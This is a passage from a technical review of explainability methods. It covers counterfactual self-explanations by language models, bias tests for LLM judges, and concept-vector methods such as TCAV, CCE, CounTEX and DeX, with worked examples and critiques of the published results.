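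Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which were not trained on these data, were less sensitive to race, gender and age than the models that were, and they attribute this to measures taken after the two models' initial training. GPT-4o's judgements of CVs fit this pattern. But when it predicted violence against nurses, its sensitivity to race was the highest of all five models (0.724) and exceeded the effect built into the data (0.484), so low sensitivity on one task is poor evidence of low sensitivity on another.

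### Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model that classifies a text can also be asked how the text would have to change to get a different label. This needs no gradients or separate search, but the answer is only a prediction of the model's behaviour and may be wrong. It can be tested by giving the model the edited text as a new input.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven models with six datasets. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 16 to a word problem about a box of sweets. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. This made the correct answer 22, and the model answered 26. A weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked. On school mathematics problems like this one, most models reached the target in fewer than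 10% of cases. The rate rose sharply when the model could still see the earlier conversation while answering its revised problem, presumably because that conversation contained the target number, so a fair test needs a new conversation.

A counterfactual edit should be small as well as reach the target, since a big enough change will flip almost any decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how much larger than necessary the edits were. Nobody can check every possible edit to ordinary text, so they used small tables written out in words. In one task, a model had to say whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so they could ask the model about every one and look up the true nearest counterfactual.

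When asked only for a counterfactual, seven models nearly always gave one that changed their decision, but the edits were far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 flipped its own decision every time. On the house task, its edits overshot the nearest solution by an average of 42% of the greatest distance in the data. When it had to make a house expensive, it gave the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum for every other feature. The model would call such a house expensive, but the example doesn't help someone selling a three-bedroom house.

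When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. On an income task, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of the answers were the true nearest counterfactual, up from 2.89% without the request.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. They ruled out unstable decisions, because 91.4% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Poor arithmetic was also not the cause, at least for o3, which identified the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. They then read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, and found no explicit attempt to predict its own decision. Telling the model to make this prediction raised the success rate only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

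Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic about large models. They tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and sentence pairs. With a plain request, the smallest Llama model flipped its own decision on 3% of the reviews and the largest on 82%. Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and they could measure excess distance, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues could measure only how much of the original text remained. Size may well help a model flip its decision without helping it find the smallest edit needed. The models in both studies are now at least a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current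 ones.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking each model to name the decisive words before changing them. The edits then stayed closer to the original in most settings, and more of them fell on words that people had marked as evidence. They conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better but less faithful. Their table only partly supports this. The prompt produced more flips than the plain request in 11 of 20 settings, though it did worse for the largest Qwen models. Their warning about appearances is still sound, because if a model relies on a spurious word, a faithful edit has to change that word, which would lower a score based on people's markings.

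One can also test explanations that a model writes in ordinary prose. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes a concept in a question, such as a person's gender, and estimates how much the model's answers shift. It then compares this effect with the influence that the model's explanations attribute to the concept.

### Testing models that act as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the answers of other models. Often there is no independently known correct grade, but a tester can still find errors by comparing the grades of two answers if they know whether the grades should differ. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias as a difference in a judge's expected score between an answer x and an edited version T(x) that preserves its facts and logic. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) creates such pairs by rewriting answers so that, as far as possible, only a superficial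 quality changes.

A counterfactual test works only if the edit leaves the relevant content unchanged. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cautiously limits its edits to spelling and punctuation. Four language models then decide which of two options a response supports, or whether it supports neither. Because the edits don't add, remove or reorder content words, the researchers assume that the original label still applies. They didn't check this for each text, and a misplaced comma can occasionally change a sentence's meaning.

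A judge that gave every answer the same score would pass all these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore includes edits that should change the score. A language model rewrites a scientific sentence to claim more than the evidence supports, while keeping its facts, style and approximate length. For example, "the drug may reduce pain" could become "the drug reduces pain". A competent judge should give the second version a lower score, and it can't rely on length or style to tell the two apart.

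Unequal treatment and unequal accuracy also need separate tests. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) changes single facts in real court documents, such as a person's gender, and queries a model separately on each version. Suppose the model recommends a year more than the real sentence for men and a year less for women. Comparing its responses across versions would show this bias, but comparing accuracy would not, because the errors are the same size for both groups.

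## Explaining an error with concept vectors

When Szegedy and colleagues sorted digits along random directions in an embedding, the digits at the far end of each direction shared visible features. If an engineer can learn which direction corresponds to stripes, she can calculate whether more stripes would have corrected an error, without editing the picture or using a generative model that might add patterns of its own. But the result describes only the embedding. She has no altered image to look at, so she has to judge the explanation by other means.

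### Learning a direction from examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector. To learn one for stripes, an analyst does the following:

1. Collect positive examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, such as random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record each picture's embedding at one chosen layer.
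3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to that classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

The examples don't have to come from the network's training data, and the method doesn't change the network. Sometimes a few pictures are enough. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues showed that a network's "dumbbell" class depended on arms, presumably because people often photograph dumbbells in use.

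Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, one for grass and one for stripes. The concept vectors are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). (In a real embedding, a concept's vector usually mixes many numbers.) Suppose also that the classifier only distinguishes zebras from horses, and that the lead of "zebra" over "horse" is −2 times grass plus 3 times stripes. Kim and colleagues measure a concept's influence by the slope of a class score h along the concept vector v:

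S = ∇h(b) · v

where b is the image's embedding. For the zebra's lead, the gradient is (−2, 3), so the slope is 3 along stripes and −2 along grass.

Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures the share of a class's images for which this slope is positive. In the example, the slope is the same for every image, so stripes get a TCAV score of 1 and grass gets 0. At earlier layers of a deep network, the slope varies between images, and the score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Because TCAV uses only the sign of the slope, a concept with a tiny effect can still score 1 if the effect is always positive.

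Training on any two sets of pictures produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. At one layer, this test ruled out dots, which had seemed important for zebras.

In two widely used image networks, TCAV confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also linked "apron" to a concept vector for women, although neither network had a class for gender. For a test with a known answer, the researchers wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely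 matched these accuracies. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a score. People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

One medical case comes close to explaining an error. A network that graded eye disease from 0 to 4 often graded mild (grade 1) cases as grade 2. The TCAV score for a type of aneurysm was fairly high for grade 1, although doctors associate these aneurysms with a higher grade. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. The score is useful for understanding the grade as a whole, but it doesn't show whether aneurysms affected the decision about any particular patient.

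TCAV scores may also help detect adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues made a network classify near-random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and an ordinary picture with invisible changes as a zebra with 99% confidence. In both cases, the distribution of TCAV scores differed from that for real zebra images. They call this a simple experiment. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to imitate the usual scores.

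### Concepts to add and remove

A slope gives the effect of a very small change, but an engineer with a misclassified image needs to know which larger change would alter the decision. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) proposes explanations called fault-lines. A fault-line is the smallest set of concepts one would have to add to or remove from an image to turn one class into another. For example, one might remove the bumps to turn a toad into a frog. Turning a goat into a sheep might require adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

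In the search described in *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a program finds the image regions that most influence each class, groups similar regions, and treats each group as a concept, so nobody has to supply the concepts. It uses TCAV's slopes to select concepts relevant to the two classes. It then changes the activations in the network's last convolutional layer until the network predicts the other class, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. (The paper describes the loss as smallest when the network still favors the original class, which must be a mistake, since the search is supposed to change the prediction.) The researchers deliberately don't produce realistic images, which they consider very difficult when the classes are so varied.

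The researchers tested fault-lines by showing people 25 images with the network's decisions and, in most groups, an explanation. Participants then predicted the network's output on eight new images. People with no background in the field scored 21.4% without explanations, 49.7% with TCAV and 69.1% with fault-lines. Specialists in computer vision scored 28.1%, 55.1% and 70.5%. These differences are large, but each group had only 12 lay people or five specialists. The researchers had also removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand, so participants saw cleaner explanations than the program produces by itself.

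### The concept bank and the loss

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) presents CCE, a method designed specifically to explain errors. The engineer supplies a misclassified image and its true label. CCE then computes how much of each concept to add to or remove from the image's embedding so that the classifier would choose that label. In slides about the method, Abid and colleagues show a zebra that a network classified as an African crocodile with 78% confidence. CCE gave "field" a score of 0.43 and "water" −0.79, which means more field and less water would have made "zebra" more probable. One remedy they suggest is to train on zebras in more varied surroundings.

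The first step is to build a concept bank. For ordinary photographs, Abid and colleagues chose 170 concepts, including objects (mirrors), settings (streets), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blur). For each concept, they collected 100 positive and 100 negative examples and trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two sets. They then discarded any concept that its classifier recognised less than 70% of the time on new pictures, which removed only "awning" and "mouse". The bank has to be built once for each network, and explaining an error then takes less than 0.3 seconds on a single processor.

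For concept i, let cᵢ be the concept vector, with length 1, and φᵢ the offset of its linear classifier. The margin of an image with embedding b is

mᵢ = cᵢ · b + φᵢ

The margin is positive if the linear classifier detects the concept, and it grows with the amount of the concept present. But a step of length 1 along a concept vector may be a large change in stripes and a small one in snow. CCE therefore multiplies each vector by dᵢᵐᵃˣ, the largest margin in the data used to learn the concept. A weight wᵢ of 1 on the scaled redness vector then adds as much redness as the reddest example had.

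CCE then looks for the weights that minimise

−log p(y | b + Σ wᵢ dᵢᵐᵃˣ cᵢ) + α Σ|wᵢ| + β|w|

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label y after the change. The first term, the cross-entropy loss, falls towards zero as p approaches 1. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights and leaves most of them at exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. The third penalises the Euclidean length of the list of weights, which discourages CCE from putting all the weight on a single concept. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01 in most of their experiments. As in the loan search, the sum combines a gap in the output with a distance, but here the distance is measured over concepts.

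### The limits on each weight

Abid and colleagues also restrict the weights. A concept's weight can't be positive if the margin shows that the concept is present, or negative if it is absent, because it makes little sense to explain an error by adding snow to a picture already full of it or removing snow that isn't there.

The amount is limited too. Because cᵢ has length 1, a weight of wᵢ changes the margin by wᵢdᵢᵐᵃˣ. After an addition, the margin must not exceed the largest one in the data:

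mᵢ + wᵢdᵢᵐᵃˣ ≤ dᵢᵐᵃˣ, so wᵢ ≤ (dᵢᵐᵃˣ − mᵢ) / dᵢᵐᵃˣ

The lower limit follows from the same reasoning. Let dᵢᵐⁱⁿ be the smallest margin in the data, which is negative because it belongs to an example without the concept. After a removal, the margin must not fall below it:

mᵢ + wᵢdᵢᵐᵃˣ ≥ dᵢᵐⁱⁿ, so wᵢ ≥ (dᵢᵐⁱⁿ − mᵢ) / dᵢᵐᵃˣ

The formula printed in the paper divides by dᵢᵐⁱⁿ instead. For a concept that is present, this divides one negative number by another and gives a lower limit of at least 1. The upper limit is 0, so no weight can satisfy both. Abid and colleagues report many negative scores, so their program presumably didn't use the formula as printed. Anyone who implements CCE from the paper would need to correct it. Dividing by the absolute value of dᵢᵐⁱⁿ would be right only if removals had a separate scale.

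With the default settings, a concept counts as present if its margin is above zero. CCE may therefore miss the explanation in the paper's abstract, where a model mistakes a zebra for a dog because the zebra's stripes are faint. If the linear classifier detects the faint stripes, CCE can't add more. Abid and colleagues provide a threshold that an engineer can raise so that CCE can add them.

The limits also apply to each concept separately, although related concepts have overlapping vectors. Adding "field" probably also raises the margin for "grass", so several permitted additions could together raise that margin above its value in any example.

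The search itself is projected gradient descent, which repeats four steps:

1. Add the weighted concept vectors to the image's embedding and run the rest of the network.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Move the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Set any weight that has crossed one of its limits back to that limit.

The program stops when the weights settle. They are the concept scores that the engineer sees.

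### A zebra in the grass

Suppose the classifier for zebras and horses receives an image of a zebra with plenty of grass and no visible stripes, and the image's embedding is (1, 0). The lead of "zebra" is −2, so the standard formula gives "zebra" a probability of 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, and the classifier chooses "horse".

Suppose also that both linear concept classifiers have their boundary at 0.5 and that margins in the data run from −1 to 1, so that the scaled vectors have length 1. Grass has a margin of 0.5, so CCE can only remove it, with a weight between −1.5 and 0. Stripes have a margin of −0.5, so CCE can only add them, with a weight between 0 and 1.5. If the weights start at zero, the first step of size 0.01 removes 0.018 of grass and adds 0.026 of stripes. These are some of the possible results:

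| Weight on grass | Weight on stripes | Changed embedding | Lead of "zebra" | Probability of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.67 | (1, 0.67) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.8 | (1, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| −0.21 | 1.5 | (0.79, 1.5) | 2.9 | 0.95 |

Adding 0.8 of stripes is enough to correct the error, but with the published settings, CCE keeps adding stripes because this lowers the loss until the weight reaches its limit of 1.5. Removing a little grass then still lowers the loss despite the added penalty, so the search ends at the last row. If the limit were higher, CCE would add 1.76 of stripes and leave the grass unchanged. An explanation can therefore include a second concept simply because the first has reached its limit.

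CCE therefore doesn't return the smallest correction, which a strict definition of a counterfactual would require. The loss also doesn't guarantee a correction. With α above about 1.5, the weights that minimize the loss would leave this zebra classified as a horse. An engineer who wants to claim that stripes would have corrected the error should check the predicted probability as well as the concept scores.

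CCE changes the embedding without producing an image, and there may be no photograph with the embedding (0.79, 1.5). A person can't tell from two numbers, or several hundred, whether they still represent a zebra, so the engineer has to assume that adding stripes leaves the true label unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for stripes and snow, but the bank also contains concepts such as "dog" and "cat". If the change CCE finds for a misclassified dog is to add "dog", that result is correct but explains almost nothing about the error.

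### Twenty planted correlations

To test CCE against a known answer, Abid and colleagues trained 20 small models, each on 750 photographs of five kinds of animal. In each model's data, one animal appeared only with a particular companion, such as dogs with snow. They then took 50 misclassified pictures of that animal without its companion and checked whether the companion was among the three concepts with the highest scores. The table gives averages over the 20 models:

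| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Median rank of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE with one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on a model without the planted correlation | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| Kim and colleagues' slope for the single image | 0.3% | 76.5 |

The one-concept version adds the full amount of each concept in turn and ranks the concepts by how much the probability of the true label rises. Most of CCE's advantage over it comes from a single model, trained on pictures in which dogs always appeared with chairs. CCE succeeded on 98% of that model's errors and the simple version on 36%. Without that model, both succeed about 94% of the time. The simple version was better on seven models, worse on six and equal on seven, so the optimisation adds little in this test. It may matter more when an error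 has several possible causes. Abid and colleagues trained another model on pictures of dogs with either water or a bed. In their examples, the simple version recommended adding water even to a picture that already contained it, whereas the limits in CCE lowered water's score.

The result for CoCoX is weak evidence against the original method. Abid and colleagues found no implementation of the algorithm in CoCoX's public code and no settings in its paper, so they wrote their own version. It used a different optimiser and left out a central step of the original, selecting concepts by class. The very low result for the slope is also hard to interpret. Abid and colleagues explain that the slope was meant for whole classes. But they retrained only the last layer of each network, where scores are linear in the embedding, so a small step and a full step along a concept should have broadly similar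 effects. Perhaps the scaling by the largest margin accounts for most of the difference.

Because the last layer is linear, adding snow changes the score for "dog" by the same amount in every picture. The 50 errors from each model differ only in their starting scores and in which concepts are already present, so the test provides closer to 20 independent observations than to 1,000. The test is also easy for CCE, because the planted fault is in the same layer where CCE searches for it.

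A high CCE score for a missing concept doesn't establish that its absence caused a particular error. On average, the models recognised the affected animal in 82% of pictures with the planted concept and 50% of pictures without it, but the difference varied widely. For dogs, accuracy fell from 76% with snow to 12% without it, so the missing snow probably contributed to nearly all the errors in pictures without it. For elephants, accuracy fell only from 82% with a building to 72% without one. Many of the elephants misclassified without a building would probably have been misclassified with one too, yet CCE ranked "building" in the top three concepts for every one of them. Adding the building concept to the embedding raises the elephant score whatever else is wrong with the picture.

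The control model has a similar complication. For birds without any planted correlation, CCE still put "water" in the top three for 66% of errors. The model may really have learned to associate birds with water, since many birds live near it, or this may be a false alarm. (The results for individual models average 7% on the control, not the 4% in the paper's summary.)

### Weaker correlations and missing concepts

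In the main test, every picture of the affected animal contained the planted concept, which is rarely true of real data. Abid and colleagues therefore repeated the test with weaker correlations. CCE still found the planted concept in most of the 20 scenarios when only about 20% of the pictures contained it. They also obtained good results with a batch mode, which computes one set of scores for many errors.

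They also removed the planted concept from the bank. These are some of the concepts with the best average ranks afterwards:

| Animal and missing concept | Five best-ranked concepts |
|---|---|
| Dog, bed | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dog, snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Dog, sand | Water, airplane, horse, blueness, mountain |
| Bear, chair | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |

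Abid and colleagues say that the results hint at the missing concept in almost all scenarios. A bed is easy to guess from the first row, and the last row at least suggests a dining room, but snow is hard to guess from cars, minibikes and headlights. The researchers knew what was missing when they read these lists. An engineer who didn't would see only a list of concepts with scores, and might collect pictures of dogs on mountains.

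### Errors with a known cause in each picture

Another experiment is better suited to explaining single errors, because the researchers altered each picture themselves. They took photographs of green Granny Smith apples that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly and gradually turned them grey. As the colour faded, the probability of the right class fell and CCE's score for "greenness" rose. In one case the network classified the apple as a mortar. The trend held for most of 25 apples, and the researchers found the same pattern for "redness" with a robin and a strawberry. The loss of colour caused the errors in these pictures, so CCE identified a cause and not just a possible remedy. However, the alteration was simple, and the concept bank contained its exact opposite.

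### Skin conditions and chest X-rays

For a more realistic test, Abid and colleagues trained a model to distinguish 114 skin conditions. Its accuracy was only 20%, in line with earlier results on the same dataset. They added eight concepts to the bank, including dark skin, skin hair and several kinds of blur. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate ones and 24 of dark skin. On 23 of 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores, meaning that reducing that concept would have made the correct diagnosis more probable.

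This is what one would expect from the imbalance, but the researchers already knew that skin tone was a likely problem when they chose the concept. The limits allow a negative score only for a concept that is present, so "dark skin type" could hardly have appeared for patients with light skin, whom the model also often misdiagnosed. A comparison with conditions for which dark skin was better represented would have been more convincing. The counts are also puzzling. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the images to training, so 24 training images of dark skin would suggest about six in the test set, too few for 24 errors.

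For other skin images, CCE attributed errors to blur, hair or too little zoom, and a dermatologist considered these plausible reasons. Sometimes it also returned "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think that the vectors for these concepts resemble a relevant skin texture that is missing from the concept bank, and that practitioners can easily discard such results. Practitioners probably can discard "ashcan" easily, but if they keep only the concepts they find plausible, they are partly choosing the explanation themselves and may discard a real but surprising cause.

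The X-ray test used a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The model was trained only on frontal images from one American institution. It performed clearly worse on images from another hospital, some of which were taken from the side. The researchers picked 150 misclassified side views at random, and "lateral view" had the most negative score in all 150. A cardiologist would expect this, since the training images included no side views.

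The results on the 150 images are probably not independent confirmations of the explanation. If CCE worked just before a linear final layer, as in the animal models, removing "lateral view" moves the pneumothorax score in the same direction on every image. It can then correct missed cases or false alarms, but not both, so a result of 150 out of 150 suggests that nearly all of these errors were of one kind. The experiment also included no misclassified frontal images, so it doesn't show how CCE would rank its concepts when the view isn't the problem. To confirm the explanation, a hospital would have to take a frontal X-ray of the same patient and see whether the model got that one right, because it couldn't edit the side view out of the original image.

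### Use by people and later versions

Abid and colleagues ran no user study, but they plan one to find out whether CCE helps people remove biases from a model. The fault-lines study doesn't show this, because its participants only had to predict what a network would do. Someone could predict a network's mistakes very well and still collect the wrong pictures for retraining it.

Other researchers have mostly changed where the concepts come from. *Discover and Cure* (2023) fills its concept bank with pictures from an image generator prompted with each concept's name, and uses the resulting vectors to reduce spurious correlations as well as find them. CounTEX, from *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023), gives the same kind of scores as CCE but derives its directions from text, and *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*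 (2024) applies a similar method in medicine. The supplement to the CounTEX paper compares its explanations with CCE's on the same type of network, a ResNet18, but only through examples, so it gives no figure to compare with the 95%. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compares a newer method, DeX, with CounTEX on the same linear classifier, using measures that include the sparsity of the explanations and how much they vary across a dataset.

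## Whether a concept score measures the concept it names

When CCE reports that more snow would have corrected an error, the word "snow" comes from the label on the pictures that somebody used to learn the vector. To act on the score, an engineer needs the answers to three questions:

- Can a linear classifier read the concept from the embedding of a new picture?
- Does the network use the concept, so that its decisions change when the concept does?
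- Does a step along the vector change that concept and nothing else?

Whether a concept is readable from a classifier's embedding, whether it affects the classifier's decisions, and whether its vector changes only that concept are separate questions. The weather may be readable from an animal classifier's embedding even if it has no effect on the classifier's decisions, and a step along the "snow" vector may raise the score for "dog" because it adds something other than snow. Abid and colleagues discarded concepts that were recognised less than 70% of the time, but this checked only whether the concepts were readable.

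### Correlated examples

Take an embedding with one number for dogs and one for snow, and a classifier whose score for "dog" is 4 × dog − 2, so it ignores snow. An engineer collects pictures of snow, and because people like to photograph sled dogs, 80% of them contain a dog. Only 10% of her random pictures do. The simplest way to get a concept vector is to subtract the average embedding of the random pictures from that of the snow pictures:

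(0.8, 1) − (0.1, 0) = (0.7, 1)

Scaled to length 1, this vector is (0.57, 0.82), and the slope of the "dog" score along it is 4 × 0.57 ≈ 2.3. The engineer would conclude that the classifier depends on snow, and might retrain it to remove a fault it doesn't have.

The same mistake can also hide a fault. Suppose another classifier recognises ships only by the water around them, with a score of 3 × water − 1. Adding a boat to a picture without water wouldn't change this score. But if every example of the concept "boat" is afloat and the random pictures show neither boats nor water, the vector points equally towards both. The slope along "boat" is then about 2.1, which makes the classifier seem to respond to boats.

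Training a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages can help with the snow pictures. If they include snow without dogs and the random pictures include dogs without snow, only the snow number separates the two sets reliably. A linear classifier can't help with the boats, because nothing in those examples distinguishes a boat from water.

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* reports that CCE gave "grass" a large negative score when explaining what would turn a Granny Smith apple into a strawberry, although the picture contained no grass. The concept bank also included "green", but many of the example pictures for "green" showed grass, and most of those for "grass" were green. CCE should remove only concepts that are present, but it tests for presence with the same linear classifier that supplies the concept's vector. If that classifier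 classifies green as grass, it will detect grass in the apple and allow CCE to remove it.

### Detecting a concept and inserting it

Even with perfectly balanced examples, the best vector for detecting a concept may be the wrong one for adding it. Suppose that snow adds 1 to the first number of an embedding, while brighter exposure by an amount β adds β to the first number and subtracts β from the second. The embedding is then

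(snow + β, −β)

The first number rises with both snow and brighter exposure, but the sum of the two numbers is the amount of snow. So the vector for detecting snow is (1, 1), while the vector for inserting it is (1, 0). Adding (1, 1) to the embedding adds two units of snow and darkens the exposure by one unit.

If a class score is the first number minus the second, a unit of snow raises the score by 1, but the score's slope along the detecting vector is 0. The slope can even have the wrong sign. If exposure subtracts only β/2 from the second number, the detecting vector becomes (1, 2), and the slope along it is −1.

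Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, ran similar simulations and then tested real networks. They made pairs of pictures that differed in one known property, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the difference between the two embeddings as the true direction. The difference between averages pointed closer to the true direction than the vector from a support vector machine did, on all three controlled datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of one network. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the property from pictures without it. CCE uses support vector machines, and its 70% rule selects vectors that detect a concept well, so passing the rule is weak evidence that a vector is suitable for adding the concept.

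Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that each concept needs both vectors. The decoding direction w reads the concept from the embedding, and the encoding direction s writes it. If d is the direction of everything unrelated, such as exposure, they require w·d = 0 and w·s = 1, which holds for the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) above. Once w is known, one can estimate the encoding direction from many embeddings x and their readings z = w·x:

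s ≈ cov(x, z) / var(z)

The encoding direction gives the average rise in each number of the embedding when the reading rises by one. In the snow example, the first number rises by one and the second doesn't change on average, so the encoding direction is (1, 0). Combining the encoding and decoding directions also shows which part of a picture contributed to a decision. The decoding direction finds the patches that contain the concept, and the encoding direction shows how strongly the concept affects the class.

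The estimate assumes that exposure varies independently of snow. Sled dogs don't vary independently of snow, so the difference between averages includes them. A linear classifier is better at ignoring dogs if its training pictures include enough exceptions, with snow or dogs but not both, but it may add a correction for exposure. An engineer therefore has to know which of these problems her pictures have before choosing a method.

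### How much the vectors vary

Concept vectors also depend on which example pictures are chosen. The CounTEX paper tested this by twice drawing 30 positive and 30 negative pictures at random from CCE's own collections. The two vectors for stripes had a cosine similarity of 0.73 (an angle of about 43°). Such differences were common across the 170 concepts, and CCE ranked the concepts very differently depending on which set of vectors it used. Abid and colleagues used 100 pictures of each kind, so their vectors should be more stable. The test also compared whole rankings, so it doesn't show how often there were changes among the top few concepts, which are the ones an engineer reads.

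In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) worked out that if the concept pictures stay the same and only the random pictures change, the variance of the concept activation vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Their experiments on images, tables, text and mixed data agree with this.

TCAV scores may still be unstable, because they depend only on whether each slope is positive. Suppose the slope is positive for 30% of a class's pictures, negative for 30% and exactly zero for the rest. Any error in the vector, however small, makes the zero slopes positive or negative, and they may all change in the same direction if the pictures have similar gradients. The score is then either 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the error. Averaging the score over several independent sets of random pictures helps, because the variance of the average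 is inversely proportional to the number of sets.

Using more random pictures makes the vector more stable, but it may still point in the wrong direction. In the sled-dog example, it would point toward a mixture of snow and dogs. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite earlier findings that a vector can change with the collection the concept pictures come from, the concept's position in the picture, and the layer. Different layers represent pictures differently, so a change of direction between them isn't an error in itself, but a score describes only its own layer.

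Someone who chooses the pictures can also manipulate the result. Suppose the score for "dog" is 4 × dog + 2 × snow, so the classifier does rely on snow, and a company wants to hide this. It could use snow pictures without dogs and make sure that half of the pictures without snow contain one. Subtracting the averages gives

(0, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1)

The slope along this vector is 4 × (−0.5) + 2 × 1 = 0, so snow appears to have no influence. Every picture has the right label, and the vector can still be used with a threshold of 0.25 to detect snow perfectly, with or without dogs, so a test of detection would not reveal the manipulation. To find it, an auditor would have to choose the pictures herself, or at least check how often other concepts occur in each set.

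### Concepts from text

CounTEX avoids collections of pictures by defining each concept in words. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts into a shared embedding space. The vector for stripes is the difference between CLIP's embeddings of "a photo of striped object" and "a photo of object". To explain another classifier, CounTEX does the following:

1. Translate the picture's embedding from the classifier's space into CLIP's, using a small trained network.
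2. Add a weighted sum of the text-based concept vectors.
3. Translate the result back with a second network and let the classifier finish its computation.
4. Adjust the weights until the decision changes to the target class.

The loss resembles CCE's, with an extra penalty on how far the embedding moves. Unlike CCE, CounTEX stops as soon as the decision changes.

This method assumes that a difference between two texts has the same meaning for pictures, and that the translation keeps whatever the classifier uses. The second assumption holds only approximately. For two ResNet classifiers, the translation error in either direction was between 30% and 46% of the typical difference between two pictures of the same class. That is accurate enough to preserve the main content, but the translation could still remove an unusual texture that the classifier relies on. A simple check would be to translate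 the embedding and then translate it back, without adding any concepts, and see whether the classifier still makes the same mistake.

CounTEX's scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts. They also compared CounTEX and CCE with lists of attributes for animals and birds. An explanation for turning a zebra into a polar bear, for example, should rank the polar bear's attributes above the zebra's. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81 and CCE between 0.58 and 0.71. But the lists describe the animals, not the classifier, so if a classifier recognised polar bears by a watermark, an explanation that named white fur would still score well and naming the watermark would add nothing to the score.

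### Concepts from the picture itself

A fixed concept bank can lack the right concept or include irrelevant ones. DeX, from *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, builds a new list for each picture. One model describes the picture in words, and a language model reduces the description to tags. DeX then subtracts the text-based vectors for every combination of up to three tags and records which subtractions change the decision. From these, it selects three that differ from each other and balance a confident new decision against a small change.

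The researchers tested DeX on a classifier that decides whether a photograph is private. DeX found an explanation for 99% of the correctly classified private photographs in one dataset and 92% in the other. According to a separate tagging model, about three quarters of the tags in these explanations were in the picture, compared with 35% of CounTEX's top three concepts on one dataset and 15% on the other. CounTEX always changed the classifier's decision, but often by altering more than 50 concepts at once. The researchers had to write their own version of CounTEX because its code wasn't public, and they partly assembled its concept bank by hand. A better bank might have narrowed the gap.

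DeX depends on the models that describe the picture. In one failure, the description mentioned six people around a table, but the tags included only things such as chairs, cups and backpacks. If the classifier had labelled the photograph private because of the people, DeX couldn't have identified them as the reason. DeX also works only by removing concepts, so it wouldn't detect that a zebra was misclassified because its stripes were missing.

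Subtracting one concept can also affect others. When the researchers subtracted "baby" from a picture's embedding, the embedding's similarity to "one year old" fell too, while its similarity to unrelated concepts mostly stayed the same. This is reasonable for two descriptions of the same child, but a similar overlap between "grass" and "green" would mislead an engineer who needs to know which of them the classifier uses.

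### Real pictures and concept hierarchies

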